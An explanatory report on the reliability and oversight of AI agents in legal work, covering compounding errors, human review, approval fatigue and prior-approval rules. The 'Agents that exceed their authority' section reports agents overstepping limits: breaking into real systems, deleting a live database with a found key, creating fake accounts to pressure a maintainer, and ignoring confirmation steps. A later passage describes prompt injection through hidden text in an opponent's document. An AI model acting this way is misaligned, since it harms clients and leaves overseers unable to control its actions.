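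AI tools also still show **poor judgment about what matters**, as far as anyone has measured it. In *VLAIR*, lawyers beat the AI products on four of the ten types of question, and Vals AI attributes their advantage to context, judgment and work across several jurisdictions. Most models in *Legal Research Bench* wrote far more than the experts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words per answer, compared with 536 for the experts, and much of the extra length covered points that nobody disputed. That is mostly a nuisance in a research memo, but in a letter to the hotel it could obscure the supplier's best argument or add a weak one.

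*LegalWorld* (2026) simulates a lawsuit from the first consultation to the appeal. All six models it tested did worse at courtroom advocacy than at drafting. Advocacy includes keeping a consistent position and arguing from the evidence. This is only indirect evidence about judgment, because a simulated opponent may be easier or harder to deal with than a real one. Questions with no single correct answer, such as whether to accept $33,000 now or hold out for more, are almost entirely missing from the benchmarks. Researchers can therefore measure some of the four types of error better than others, and the best-measured type has improved the most.

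### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps to prepare the supplier's claim, such as opening an email, reading the interest clause or working out a deadline. It gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects any of them, the chance that all 50 steps are right is 0.99 multiplied by itself 50 times:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605, or about 61%

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
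|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

Fifty steps is not many for an agent. GPT-5.5 averaged 67 tool calls per question in *Legal Research Bench*. The calculation explains why a system that seems almost perfect in a demonstration can disappoint on a whole case, but both its assumptions are doubtful.

Errors are often not independent, because one mistake can cause several others. If the agent misreads an 8% interest rate as 12%, the demand letter, the claim and the settlement figures will all be wrong. Errors are then concentrated in fewer files, so at the same average error rate more than 61% of files would be free of mistakes.

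The published scores show this bunching. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4% of the marks on lists averaging 9.4 criteria. If its errors had been independent, it would have met every criterion on about 23% of questions, but it met them all on 42.9%. The comparison is rough, since some criteria carry more marks than others and the lists vary in length. For a law firm, bunching means that more files are free of errors than if errors were independent, but the files with errors contain more of them.

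The second assumption fails when a person or a system catches an error in time. For example, a search for a misremembered case may return nothing, or the court's portal may reject a form with an empty box. If the agent or a lawyer caught half the errors before they mattered, the failure rate per step would fall to 0.5%, and about 78% of the 50-step tasks would finish without an uncorrected error. Some steps are checks, which may be one reason Drozdov and colleagues found that models making more tool calls were not reliably better or worse.

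Correction has limits too. A model that misread a clause may misread it again when it checks its work, and an agent can't correct an offer once the hotel has accepted it. Where an error happens in the 50 steps therefore matters as much as how likely it is, but the calculation doesn't account for where errors happen. It also gives a misspelt name the same weight as a missed deadline.

### Agents that exceed their authority

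An agent can also do harm without getting the law wrong, by taking a step that nobody authorised. McNaught (2026), in *The rogue agent breach of Medicare highlights the importance of AI literacy*, argues that lawyers focus too narrowly on citations, and gives the example of an OpenAI agent that breached Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

It was one of several such incidents in 2026. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In a test by the UK AI Security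 Institute, a government body, an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

In *Legal agentic AI and the problem of rule-bending or breaking* (Legal Futures, 2026), Tom Sorell, a philosopher at Warwick University, and two co-authors ask what such incidents mean for lawyers. They argue that developers of general-purpose models have not prioritised training them to follow rules while carrying out a user's task, and that this produces "rogue" behaviour. If they are right, this is a serious problem for law firms, because a lawyer's AI agent has to follow conduct rules, court rules and the client's instructions while pursuing a result.

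Sorell and his co-authors give the example of Zack Shapiro, an American lawyer who handles mergers with Claude instead of a specialist legal product. The night before a deal was due to close, the buyer's lawyers demanded new terms. Shapiro uploaded the documents, and within minutes Claude found that two of the demands contradicted statements the buyer had already confirmed. Claude drafts replies in Shapiro's style, and Shapiro reviews them. Any tendency to bend rules can do only limited damage here, because Claude isn't allowed to send anything. It would matter much more if Shapiro let Claude answer the emails while he slept.

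Specialist legal products may have the same problem, because many run on the same models. OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra with settings and tools for legal work, which companies including Harvey can build into their own software. Those settings might improve an agent's behaviour, but a good score for legal research wouldn't show that they had.

Telling an agent to obey the rules doesn't ensure that it will. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports tests of agents explicitly told to follow EU law. The best model complied in roughly 70% of cases, and no open-weight model exceeded 39%. The researchers chose scenarios where agents might well break the law, so the violation rate in routine office work should be much lower. Still, the results support Sorell's premise, and a firm shouldn't rely on a written instruction alone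 to stop an agent from accepting less than $32,000.

The cybersecurity tests make the models look worse than they would in ordinary legal work. The testers wanted to see what the models could do, so they gave them attacks to carry out, and the UK institute had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. An agent collecting $40,000 from a hotel has no instruction to break into anything. The belief that the scenario was simulated is a weaker explanation for the attacks, because when the institute replayed it and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less.

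A case from ordinary work is more relevant to lawyers. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a coding agent at PocketOS, a small maker of car rental software. In April, the agent ran into a problem with its login details while working in a test area. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live customer database. Nobody had asked the agent to attack anything or told it the work was a simulation.

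Those conditions could easily arise in a law office. Lawyers keep passwords in emails, and an agent that has to read the case file may also be able to read the mailbox. Suppose the deadline for suing the hotel is midnight and the agent is not authorized to file. If it finds the lawyer's login for the court's portal in an old email, it could file the claim anyway. An instruction to wait for confirmation might not stop it. The Open Legal Blog Archive (2026) describes a user named Yue whose agent ignored a confirmation step, and warns that a similar failure in a law practice could breach confidentiality or destroy evidence.

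Law offices also lack some of a laboratory's protection. Researchers watch their tests closely and record what the model does, but a small firm may not look at an agent's log until a client complains. To keep an agent from filing, a firm therefore has to both withhold the filing permission and keep the lawyer's portal password out of any folder the agent can open.

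## Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

If a firm doesn't let its AI agent file a claim against a hotel, a lawyer has to approve the filing. This protects the hotel only if the lawyer notices what is wrong with the claim. Human reviewers caught about one in seven planted errors in one experiment, but most of an AI tool's mistakes in another. How many errors they caught depended largely on what they were checking, whether they could see the evidence for it, and how much they had already approved.

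### Why a good draft is hard to check

**Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A lawyer who would question a 12% interest rate in a trainee's letter may let it pass in a letter from a tool that has been right all month. **Approval fatigue** occurs when people have to approve so many requests that they stop paying close attention to each one. The two can occur separately. One lawyer may trust the first AI draft of the morning too much, before any fatigue has set in, and another may approve the two-hundredth despite distrusting the tool.

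Fluent writing makes errors harder to find. A partner can often tell from clumsy prose that a trainee didn't understand the case, but a language model writes equally smooth sentences whether or not it has read the contract correctly. Reviewers also have to read a lot of correct text to find an error, since the best agents met about 96% of the graders' criteria on long assignments.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, distinguishes errors that are present in a draft, such as a misquoted case, from errors of omission. Suppose the supplier's contract excludes liability for lost profits, and the draft reply to the hotel's counterclaim never mentions it. A lawyer could find every sentence of the reply accurate and still miss the supplier's best defence. Williams, who works for a New York appeal court, argues that a reviewer can find such a gap only by redoing the work. That is slightly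 too strong, because an experienced commercial lawyer would expect such a clause and look for it, though an unusual clause would be much easier to miss.

A misread source is harder to catch than an invented one, because checking that the case exists doesn't reveal the error. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described research tools that give a reasonable-sounding answer and cite a real case that doesn't support it. Small changes of wording are also easy to miss. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) give the example of "will" and "shall", and point out that a reviewer must first notice that the AI made a choice and then know enough to judge it.

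### Experiments with law students and judges

The most relevant experiment concerns undefended debt claims. If the hotel ignored the supplier's claim, the supplier could ask for a default judgment, which a court grants because the defendant hasn't responded. In Los Angeles, court attorneys check these requests against more than a dozen legal requirements and spend about four minutes on each case. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment after human review without AI (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). In 4% of the cases, reviewers had missed a major defect, such as an expired time limit, that should have prevented the judgment. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount.

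The researchers built an assistant that checks each requirement, recommends an answer and quotes the passages it relied on. They trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 real cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The students randomly selected to see the assistant's advice were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than the others, and about a quarter faster.

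The students also caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But they sometimes accepted wrong advice on a point that students without the assistant got right, as automation bias would predict. In each group, eleven reviews concerned a case that the court should have rejected outright. Students rejected the case in eight of these reviews (73%) without the assistant and in nine (82%) with it.

The students worked in favourable conditions, with a checklist, more time than court staff get, and yes-or-no recommendations with the evidence attached. A lawyer approving an open-ended letter has a harder job. But the students were new to the work, and experienced staff might catch more errors.

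Judges deciding on bail have resisted machine advice more than automation bias would suggest. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed their randomised trial of a risk score in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score uses a person's age and criminal record to predict whether they will miss a hearing or commit a new crime, and a formula turns it into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of 1,891 cases, chosen at random.

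The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge hadn't seen it and 75.5% when the judge had. The advice therefore changed few decisions, and it didn't make them more accurate. The statistician Kosuke Imai and his colleagues also estimated that following the score alone would have produced more mistakes than the judge made, mostly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble.

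*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews this trial and other research on risk scores, and finds no sign that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, the influence of such scores on sentencing fell over time. This is good evidence that professionals don't always defer to a machine, but it may not carry over to approving drafts. A judge hears the bail case anyway and can ignore the score without extra work, whereas a lawyer who opens a finished letter starts from the tool's account of the dispute and has to write another letter if they reject it.

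Fake citations in court filings are a different kind of evidence, since each got past the person who filed it. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) reports that lawyers in the early cases repeatedly told courts they hadn't known AI could invent things. That ignorance can't explain *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams describes, because the law firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output, and one of its lawyers filed invented citations anyway. These cases don't reveal a catch rate, because nobody counts the fake citations that lawyers delete before filing.

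### Evidence from other work

Some of the worst results come from a 2023 experiment, cited in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), in which radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. Their accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when the suggestions were wrong. Experience reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In another experiment, recruiters who had a high-quality AI assessed CVs less carefully and less well than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. A law firm that upgrades its tool may therefore lose part of the benefit because its lawyers check less.

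Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combine the results of many experiments on people working with AI. Their first meta-analysis, from 2024, covered 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that the losses occurred in decision tasks, while content creation showed gains, and that the experiments from 2022–23 showed no overall effect.

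The October 2026 update covers 420 papers, all on generative AI. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, people alone or AI alone. Newer AI has not eliminated this shortfall.

Adding a human reviewer can make the result worse. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. If people started from the AI's answers, they must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. A lawyer makes this kind of error by changing a filing deadline that the AI got right.

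These averages are a poor guide to any particular legal task, because results varied widely between experiments and the measures included speed and creativity as well as accuracy. But they undermine the assumption that a human check can only help. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the link may not be causal. For the hotel's counterclaim, the tool might collect the repair records while the lawyer works out the defence, instead of the lawyer checking a reply the tool has already written.

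### How approval becomes automatic

The best data on approval fatigue come from software developers, because a coding agent may ask for permission many times a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off, and 62% of users have at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for system commands.

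A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because it published the figures to justify making the automated check the default. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. A lawyer whose licence is at stake would probably refuse more often. But low stakes don't explain the decline during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also reports that an earlier version of the automated check let through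 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and advises against using the check in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, compared with 3% of the individual requests. People seem to pay more attention to one decision about what the agent will do than to a long series of small permissions.

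Reviewers may also become less strict over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from the reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about all code. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, partly because the people whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. However, better AI code would have had the same effect, and they had no direct measure of its quality.

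Reviewers sometimes miss errors because the approval request leaves out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request didn't contain enough information to judge, for example because it named a script without showing what the script would do. A lawyer who sees only the question "File claim?" can't judge whether to approve the filing either.

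A lawyer who reviews a document carefully may not check as carefully what an AI tool is about to do with it. They might correct a settlement letter line by line and then approve sending it to the wrong address. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), researchers know little about whether developers who review an agent's code closely also look closely at the actions they are asked to approve.

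### Missed errors when volume doubles

Suppose a firm's AI tool produces 1,000 drafts a month, of which 30 contain a serious error, such as a wrong deadline. A reviewer who catches 60% of the errors finds 18 and misses 12. The firm then doubles the number of drafts without hiring another reviewer, and the catch rate falls to 40%.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Serious errors | 30 | 60 |
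| Catch rate | 60% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 18 | 24 |
| Errors missed | 12 | 36 |
| Errors missed per 1,000 drafts | 12 | 18 |

With twice as many drafts, the reviewer now misses three times as many errors. Of the 24 additional missed errors, 12 come from the higher volume and 12 from the lower catch rate. To keep missed errors at 12, the reviewer would have had to catch 80% of all errors. The firm may not notice the problem, because the reviewer is correcting more drafts than before.

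The catch rates are made up, but they might fall because the reviewer has less time for each draft. Spending ten minutes on each of 1,000 drafts takes 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. In the same hours, the reviewer can spend only five minutes on each of 2,000 drafts. A more accurate tool would reduce the number of missed errors, but not necessarily to its original level. If the tool's error rate halved, the 2,000 drafts would contain 30 errors, and at the lower catch rate the reviewer would miss 18 of them, compared with 12 originally.

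### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh work at the AI company Hugging Face, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society.

They argue that an agent produces plans, actions and text faster than a person can follow, and its user has other work to finish, so the user takes shortcuts, such as trusting a plan because it reads well. Because the agent does the work, the user also gets less practice at it and becomes worse at recognising mistakes. Developers may then train the next system on the user's hasty approvals, which rewards output that is easy to approve.

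In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is for the rare occasion when it fails. For example, a trainee solicitor who has never worked out a time limit for suing will struggle to spot a wrong one.

Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that attention fades over a long run of approvals. The evidence for the loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues rely on research into other kinds of automation, developers' own accounts, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. The brain connectivity finding is only distantly related to whether a reviewer would miss a deadline in a draft claim. They describe the training loop only as a potential one.

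Other evidence suggests that some users adapt. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often when something seemed unusual. They may still have been paying attention, but by watching the agent work instead of approving each step. The study doesn't show how many errors they missed, and interrupting works badly for an agent that emails offers, because the email may already have been sent.

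Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a plan they may not have followed. This is a good reason to expect slower adaptation, but it doesn't rule adaptation out. Their claim is convincing for a long day of approvals, but it hasn't been shown to hold over a career.

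### Can a duty to review do harm?

Ben Green raised a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, so the policies create a false sense of security that legitimises flawed systems. A welfare agency, for example, can point to the official who signs each decision instead of defending its algorithm. Green would require the agency to show, before adopting a system, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public could then review the agency's reasons.

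Williams finds a similar problem in New York's rules on legal AI, which tell lawyers to review AI output carefully even though nobody has measured how well such review works for each task. Williams argues that policies like the one in *Withers* create an "illusion of diligence".

Green's argument applies only partly to law firms. Clients can usually switch firms, an option that people claiming benefits from a state don't have. Removing the duty to review also wouldn't improve the AI tool, and it would leave the court with nobody to sanction. The argument is strongest against approval steps that are mainly a formality. Alabama's bar recommends a documented checkpoint before an agent acts, but the document may show only that somebody clicked. The firm would have to measure how many errors the checkpoint catches to learn whether it works.

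A reviewer who couldn't have caught an error may still take the blame for it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Datoo similarly compares a nominal solicitor to a fuse.

How fair it is to blame someone depends on what they could have done. The lawyer in *Withers* could have looked up the citations. A partner who buys a tool and sets the targets can change either. A junior lawyer with forty drafts to approve by noon has much less control, but may be the one who released the claim with the wrong date. Rule 5.1 offers the junior lawyer some protection because it makes a firm's managers responsible for the firm's systems.

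People without lawyers are in the weakest position to catch AI errors. Since June 2026, New York judges have been able to adopt a model rule that requires anyone filing AI-assisted papers to review them carefully and make sure they contain no invented cases. A signature certifies the review, and the court can impose sanctions if the review was inadequate. A tenant who relied on a chatbot may not know how to check a case. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) that people without subscriptions to commercial legal databases are at a disadvantage.

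### What helps reviewers

Defenders of human review can argue that many of these failures occur because people review badly presented material in a hurry. Showing the source beside each claim is the best-tested improvement. Worledge and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which giving users checkable evidence reduced over-reliance, while free-form explanations increased it. They also describe a trial with 206 law students where highlighting parts of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

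Their experiment can't isolate the effect of sources, because every student who received the assistant's advice also received the quotations. Citations can also mislead users, who took their mere presence as a sign of accuracy in research cited by Mitchell and colleagues. And a quotation from the contract won't alert the lawyer to a different clause that the tool overlooked.

More time probably helps, but the evidence is indirect. The assistants who audited the Los Angeles cases averaged 14 minutes on each and found four cases with defects that the court had missed. But they also had detailed guidelines, and three of them checked every case. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the median time before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments fell, so a long gap between draft and approval isn't evidence of careful reading.

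The effect of training is harder to assess. Both groups of students in the Los Angeles experiment had the same training, so the results don't show what it added. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 law students in India, where those who had come across fabricated citations said they checked more often. Seeing a real error may teach people to check, but people who check often are also more likely to find errors.

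A firm could create that experience by seeding drafts with known errors. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of bags. Mitchell and colleagues recommend the method for overseeing agents, and suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error should get a break, different work or retraining. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can measure attention, but it used only one per tester, so it couldn't show whether people improve with practice.

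Software can take over some of the checking. Liu and colleagues tested five models on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs that contained planted citation errors. GPT-5, a model from 2025, found 84.4% of them, but only about 40% of its warnings were correct, judging by its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms. All five models did poorly on subtle errors, so a lawyer would still have to read the cases.

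Reviewers also need real authority to reject the AI's output. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers who don't benefit from approving it and removing targets that discourage careful checking. The bail trial is encouraging, although it didn't test this, because the judge was free to reject the recommendation and did so in about a quarter of the cases where it was available. An associate has less freedom to reject a draft letter when a partner has promised it to the client by five o'clock.

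Authority to override an AI tool helps only if the reviewer has good judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges in which some did better than the algorithm's recommendations and others did worse. The better judges were less likely to release people with violent charges or aggravating circumstances. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which was a weak predictor of their behavior.

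## Should AI systems be allowed to act without prior approval?

A lawyer who charges $300 an hour and spends ten minutes checking an AI tool's draft adds $50 to the cost of a case. That is a small expense on a $40,000 claim, but on a claim for a $50 plane ticket it is as much as the client could win. People who want AI systems to act without prior approval tend to have small claims in mind, while their opponents tend to think of irreversible actions.

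### Arguments for unsupervised action

Low-income Americans get no help, or not enough, with 92% of their civil legal problems, according to the Legal Services Corporation's *LSC Budget Request FY 2027*. The figure comes from a 2021 survey that Slosar reported in *The Justice Gap* (2022). The legal aid organisations that the Corporation funds turn away 49% of eligible applicants, or 1.8 million people a year. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Board surveyed 17,688 people of all incomes in 2023. Of those with a legal need, 32% had one that went unmet, mainly because they couldn't get professional help.

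Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, argue that mandatory human review keeps AI from filling this gap because it makes each case more expensive and limits how many cases a service can take. In their example, an airline cancels Joe's $50 flight and won't refund him. A lawyer would charge $500, so Joe has little reason to sue, but an AI adviser that charges $10 could make the claim worth bringing. Butler (2026), in *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations*, writes that most people are choosing between an AI tool and nothing. Markovich (2026), in *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services*, would therefore ask whether a tool is better than no help.

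However, the argument is about the cost of a lawyer's review, and Joe can approve his own claim for free. He wouldn't catch a legal error, but he could stop the service from accepting a $5 voucher. Markovich, who heads the Justice Technology Association, would also keep the licensing rules for people who represent others in court or affect the integrity of proceedings. The access argument therefore supports AI advice that no lawyer has read more than agents that act without anyone's approval.

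AI help can also leave people worse off than no help. Amir and colleagues point out that courts have penalised people without lawyers for AI errors in their filings. Suppose Joe has a 60% chance of winning $50 and pays the $10 fee, for an expected gain of $20. A 1% risk of a $5,000 penalty turns that into an expected loss of $30, and Joe may not know the risk exists. Cheaper drafting also may not make results cheaper. Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, describe three bottlenecks between better AI and affordable justice, including escalation between opponents. If the supplier and the hotel can both produce forty-page letters at no cost, each has to deal with the other's letters.

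Another argument against requiring prior approval is that approving each step would slow an agent to the pace of its reviewer. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which is about AI agents in general, argues that a way of applying the law must operate "at the speed at which agents act". It proposes stating the law in a form that agents can conform to, which would mean more automatic checks, not fewer checks overall.

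Most legal work leaves time for a person to approve an action first. The supplier loses little if a counter-offer waits until morning. The hard case is a deadline for suing that expires at midnight when nobody can reach the lawyer. If the agent doesn't file, the supplier may lose $40,000, whereas the lawyer can often amend or withdraw a flawed claim. The supplier and its lawyer could sensibly authorise that one filing in advance, although California's guidance would still require a lawyer to review the document first.

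Amir and colleagues also argue that review gives false comfort, and the experiments on reviewers partly bear them out. But a weak check can still be worth paying for. Leaving aside any errors the reviewer introduces, review pays for itself when

chance of a serious error × share of errors caught × loss from an error > cost of the review

If the agent makes a fatal error in 1% of cases and the lawyer catches 40% of those errors, a $50 review of the supplier's claim saves $160 on average. Reviewing Joe's claim saves 20 cents on average, and even a perfect reviewer would save only 50 cents. The size of the claim matters more here than the quality of the review. The calculation leaves out the effect of false comfort, such as a manager who stops testing the tool because a lawyer signs everything.

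Human lawyers make mistakes, so a fair test would compare AI agents with lawyers as they actually work. Zarina Lawley of the broker Miller Insurance told the Law Gazette that the most expensive claims against solicitors typically arise from senior lawyers' work. Niya Phiri, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, expects courts to eventually consider a solicitor's use of AI when deciding whether the solicitor met the required standard. Firms that avoid AI could then be at a disadvantage.

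Senior lawyers also handle the largest matters, so costly claims don't show that they err more often. The comparison with actual practice can even favour prior approval. A firm that already uses an agent is choosing between the agent alone and the agent with a lawyer reading its work, and may not be considering a lawyer working without AI. AI products have outscored lawyers on research questions, but those tests didn't cover the decision to send the answer to the hotel.

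Perhaps AI agents could be given more autonomy as they prove reliable, as trainees are. IAALS's *Regulating AI in Legal Services* recommends basing regulation on evidence of how people use these tools, where risks arise and where the tools help. Amir and colleagues would start with errors that are easy to identify and price, such as missed filing deadlines, and move on to strategic advice later. Some evidence will come from a one-year pilot, announced by the Legal Services Corporation on 2 December 2026, in which seven legal aid organisations will test Microsoft 365 Copilot, a general office assistant.

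It takes many cases to show that an agent rarely makes serious errors. An agent that has handled 600 claims without one could still have a true error rate as high as one in 200, because an agent with that rate would get through 600 claims cleanly about 5% of the time (0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). To lower that limit to one in 1,000, the firm would need about 3,000 clean claims, and it would have to restart the count if it switched to a new model. A clean record in debt claims is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle evictions. A track record is still the most persuasive argument for unsupervised action, because it makes the agent's permissions depend on results that could also count against it.

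### Arguments for prior approval

A court can suspend a lawyer but has no comparable way to discipline a program. Cathy Gellis suggests in Techdirt's *Not Ready For Prime Time* (2026) that a truly autonomous AI might someday take the bar exam and answer to clients as lawyers do. Until then, Gellis argues, lawyers must not substitute an AI tool's output for their own judgment. The legal software company Filevine similarly argues in the National Law Review's *From Human-in-the-Loop to Human-at-the-Helm* (2026) that an accountable person should make the final decision in serious matters.

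Discipline doesn't depend on prior approval, though. A lawyer who gives an agent permission to send letters is answerable for a bad one whether or not the lawyer read it. Bajina objects that responsibility a solicitor has no way to exercise "is not accountability at all", but the solicitor did decide which permissions to grant, and a regulator can reasonably punish carelessness in granting them. The argument shows that somebody must be responsible for the agent, but not that this person must read every letter.

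A better reason to require approval is that some acts can't be undone. Filevine would require a human "release click" before an agent emails a client, an opponent or a court, so that the firm isn't bound by statements the agent had no authority to make. Suppose the agent tries to sound reasonable and tells the hotel that two of the ovens were faulty. The hotel can use that admission to support its $9,000 counterclaim, and a later denial will look weak. If the agent attaches the lawyer's advice on the weak points of the case, the supplier may lose the privilege that kept the advice confidential. A court might order the hotel's lawyer to return the document, but the lawyer would still know what was in it.

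Requiring approval works less well against missed time limits, because these are omissions, and an agent can even miss a time limit while waiting for an approval nobody gives. Much of an agent's work, such as sending payment reminders, is also easy to correct. However, the argument for requiring approval is very strong when an agent would make an admission, accept an offer or disclose a privileged document.

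An agent can also repeat one fault across many clients. ACEDS's *Agentic AI Liability* gives the example of an agent that manages discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. If it misapplies a filter, it could exclude relevant documents in several cases before anyone notices. Prior approval might not help much here, because a lawyer who looks at the selected documents can't see the missing ones. It would be more useful to let the agent work on a few cases and compare its selection with a lawyer's before letting it start the rest.

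An AI agent may also mistake a sentence in an opponent's document for an instruction, because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the documents it reads as text. For example, the hotel's repair report could contain a line in white letters on a white page telling any AI reader to reply with its client's lowest acceptable figure. Planting such a line is called **prompt injection**. In a consensus report that followed a meeting of AI safety researchers in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list defences against it among the research priorities for AI agents. A lawyer who planted such a line would risk discipline, but a witness or a contractor could also plant one. An agent's good record gives little reassurance, because an attacker can choose a document unlike any the agent has handled before.

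Firms can reduce this risk without approving every action. Bengio and colleagues recommend "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that reads the hotel's documents but has no access to the supplier's $32,000 floor can't reveal it. A negotiating agent needs both the documents and the floor, so a person should approve what it sends. Even then, the reviewer would notice a leaked figure more easily than a counter-offer that hidden text had made $1,000 too generous.

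Clients also want things they don't state. Gellis argues that they hire lawyers for judgment, which AI cannot yet replace. Filevine gives the analogy of a building foreman who is told to pour a foundation by Friday. The concrete can't arrive until Monday, so the foreman hires a new crew at a 50% premium without asking. Similarly, a supplier owed $40,000 by a hotel owner might also hope to equip the owner's next two restaurants. An agent told to recover as much as possible could get the money by threatening to make the debt public, but the supplier could lose the customer.

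But lawyers misjudge their clients too, and some clients want only the money. A supplier with 200 small unpaid invoices to customers it will never deal with again has few unspoken wishes that an agent could violate. This objection is strongest in negotiation and weakest in routine debt collection.

Finally, approval requires people who can recognise a bad draft. In IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms*, the insurance broker Sean Burke lists the erosion of professional judgment as a risk of relying on AI. If agents do the research and drafting that junior lawyers used to learn from, a firm may have few competent reviewers in ten years. The concern is plausible, though most of the evidence for lost skill comes from other occupations.

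But a junior lawyer who spends all day approving an agent's letters also gets little practice at writing them, so the objection is mainly to giving agents the work, and requiring prior approval doesn't answer it. Filevine suggests training new associates to audit an agent's reasoning. That would teach them something, but probably not how to negotiate. A firm could also have trainees do every tenth file without the agent, if it is willing to bear the cost.

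### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

Suppose an agent lets the time limit pass and the supplier can no longer sue the hotel. The supplier could sue its lawyer for malpractice, but it would generally have to prove that the lawyer failed to take reasonable care and that it would otherwise have recovered money from the hotel. ACEDS describes the standard of care as "technology-neutral", so using an agent doesn't lower it. The lawyer would probably be liable if they never checked the agent's calendar, but might not be if they kept a second calendar and checked both every week, even though the supplier would still have lost $40,000.

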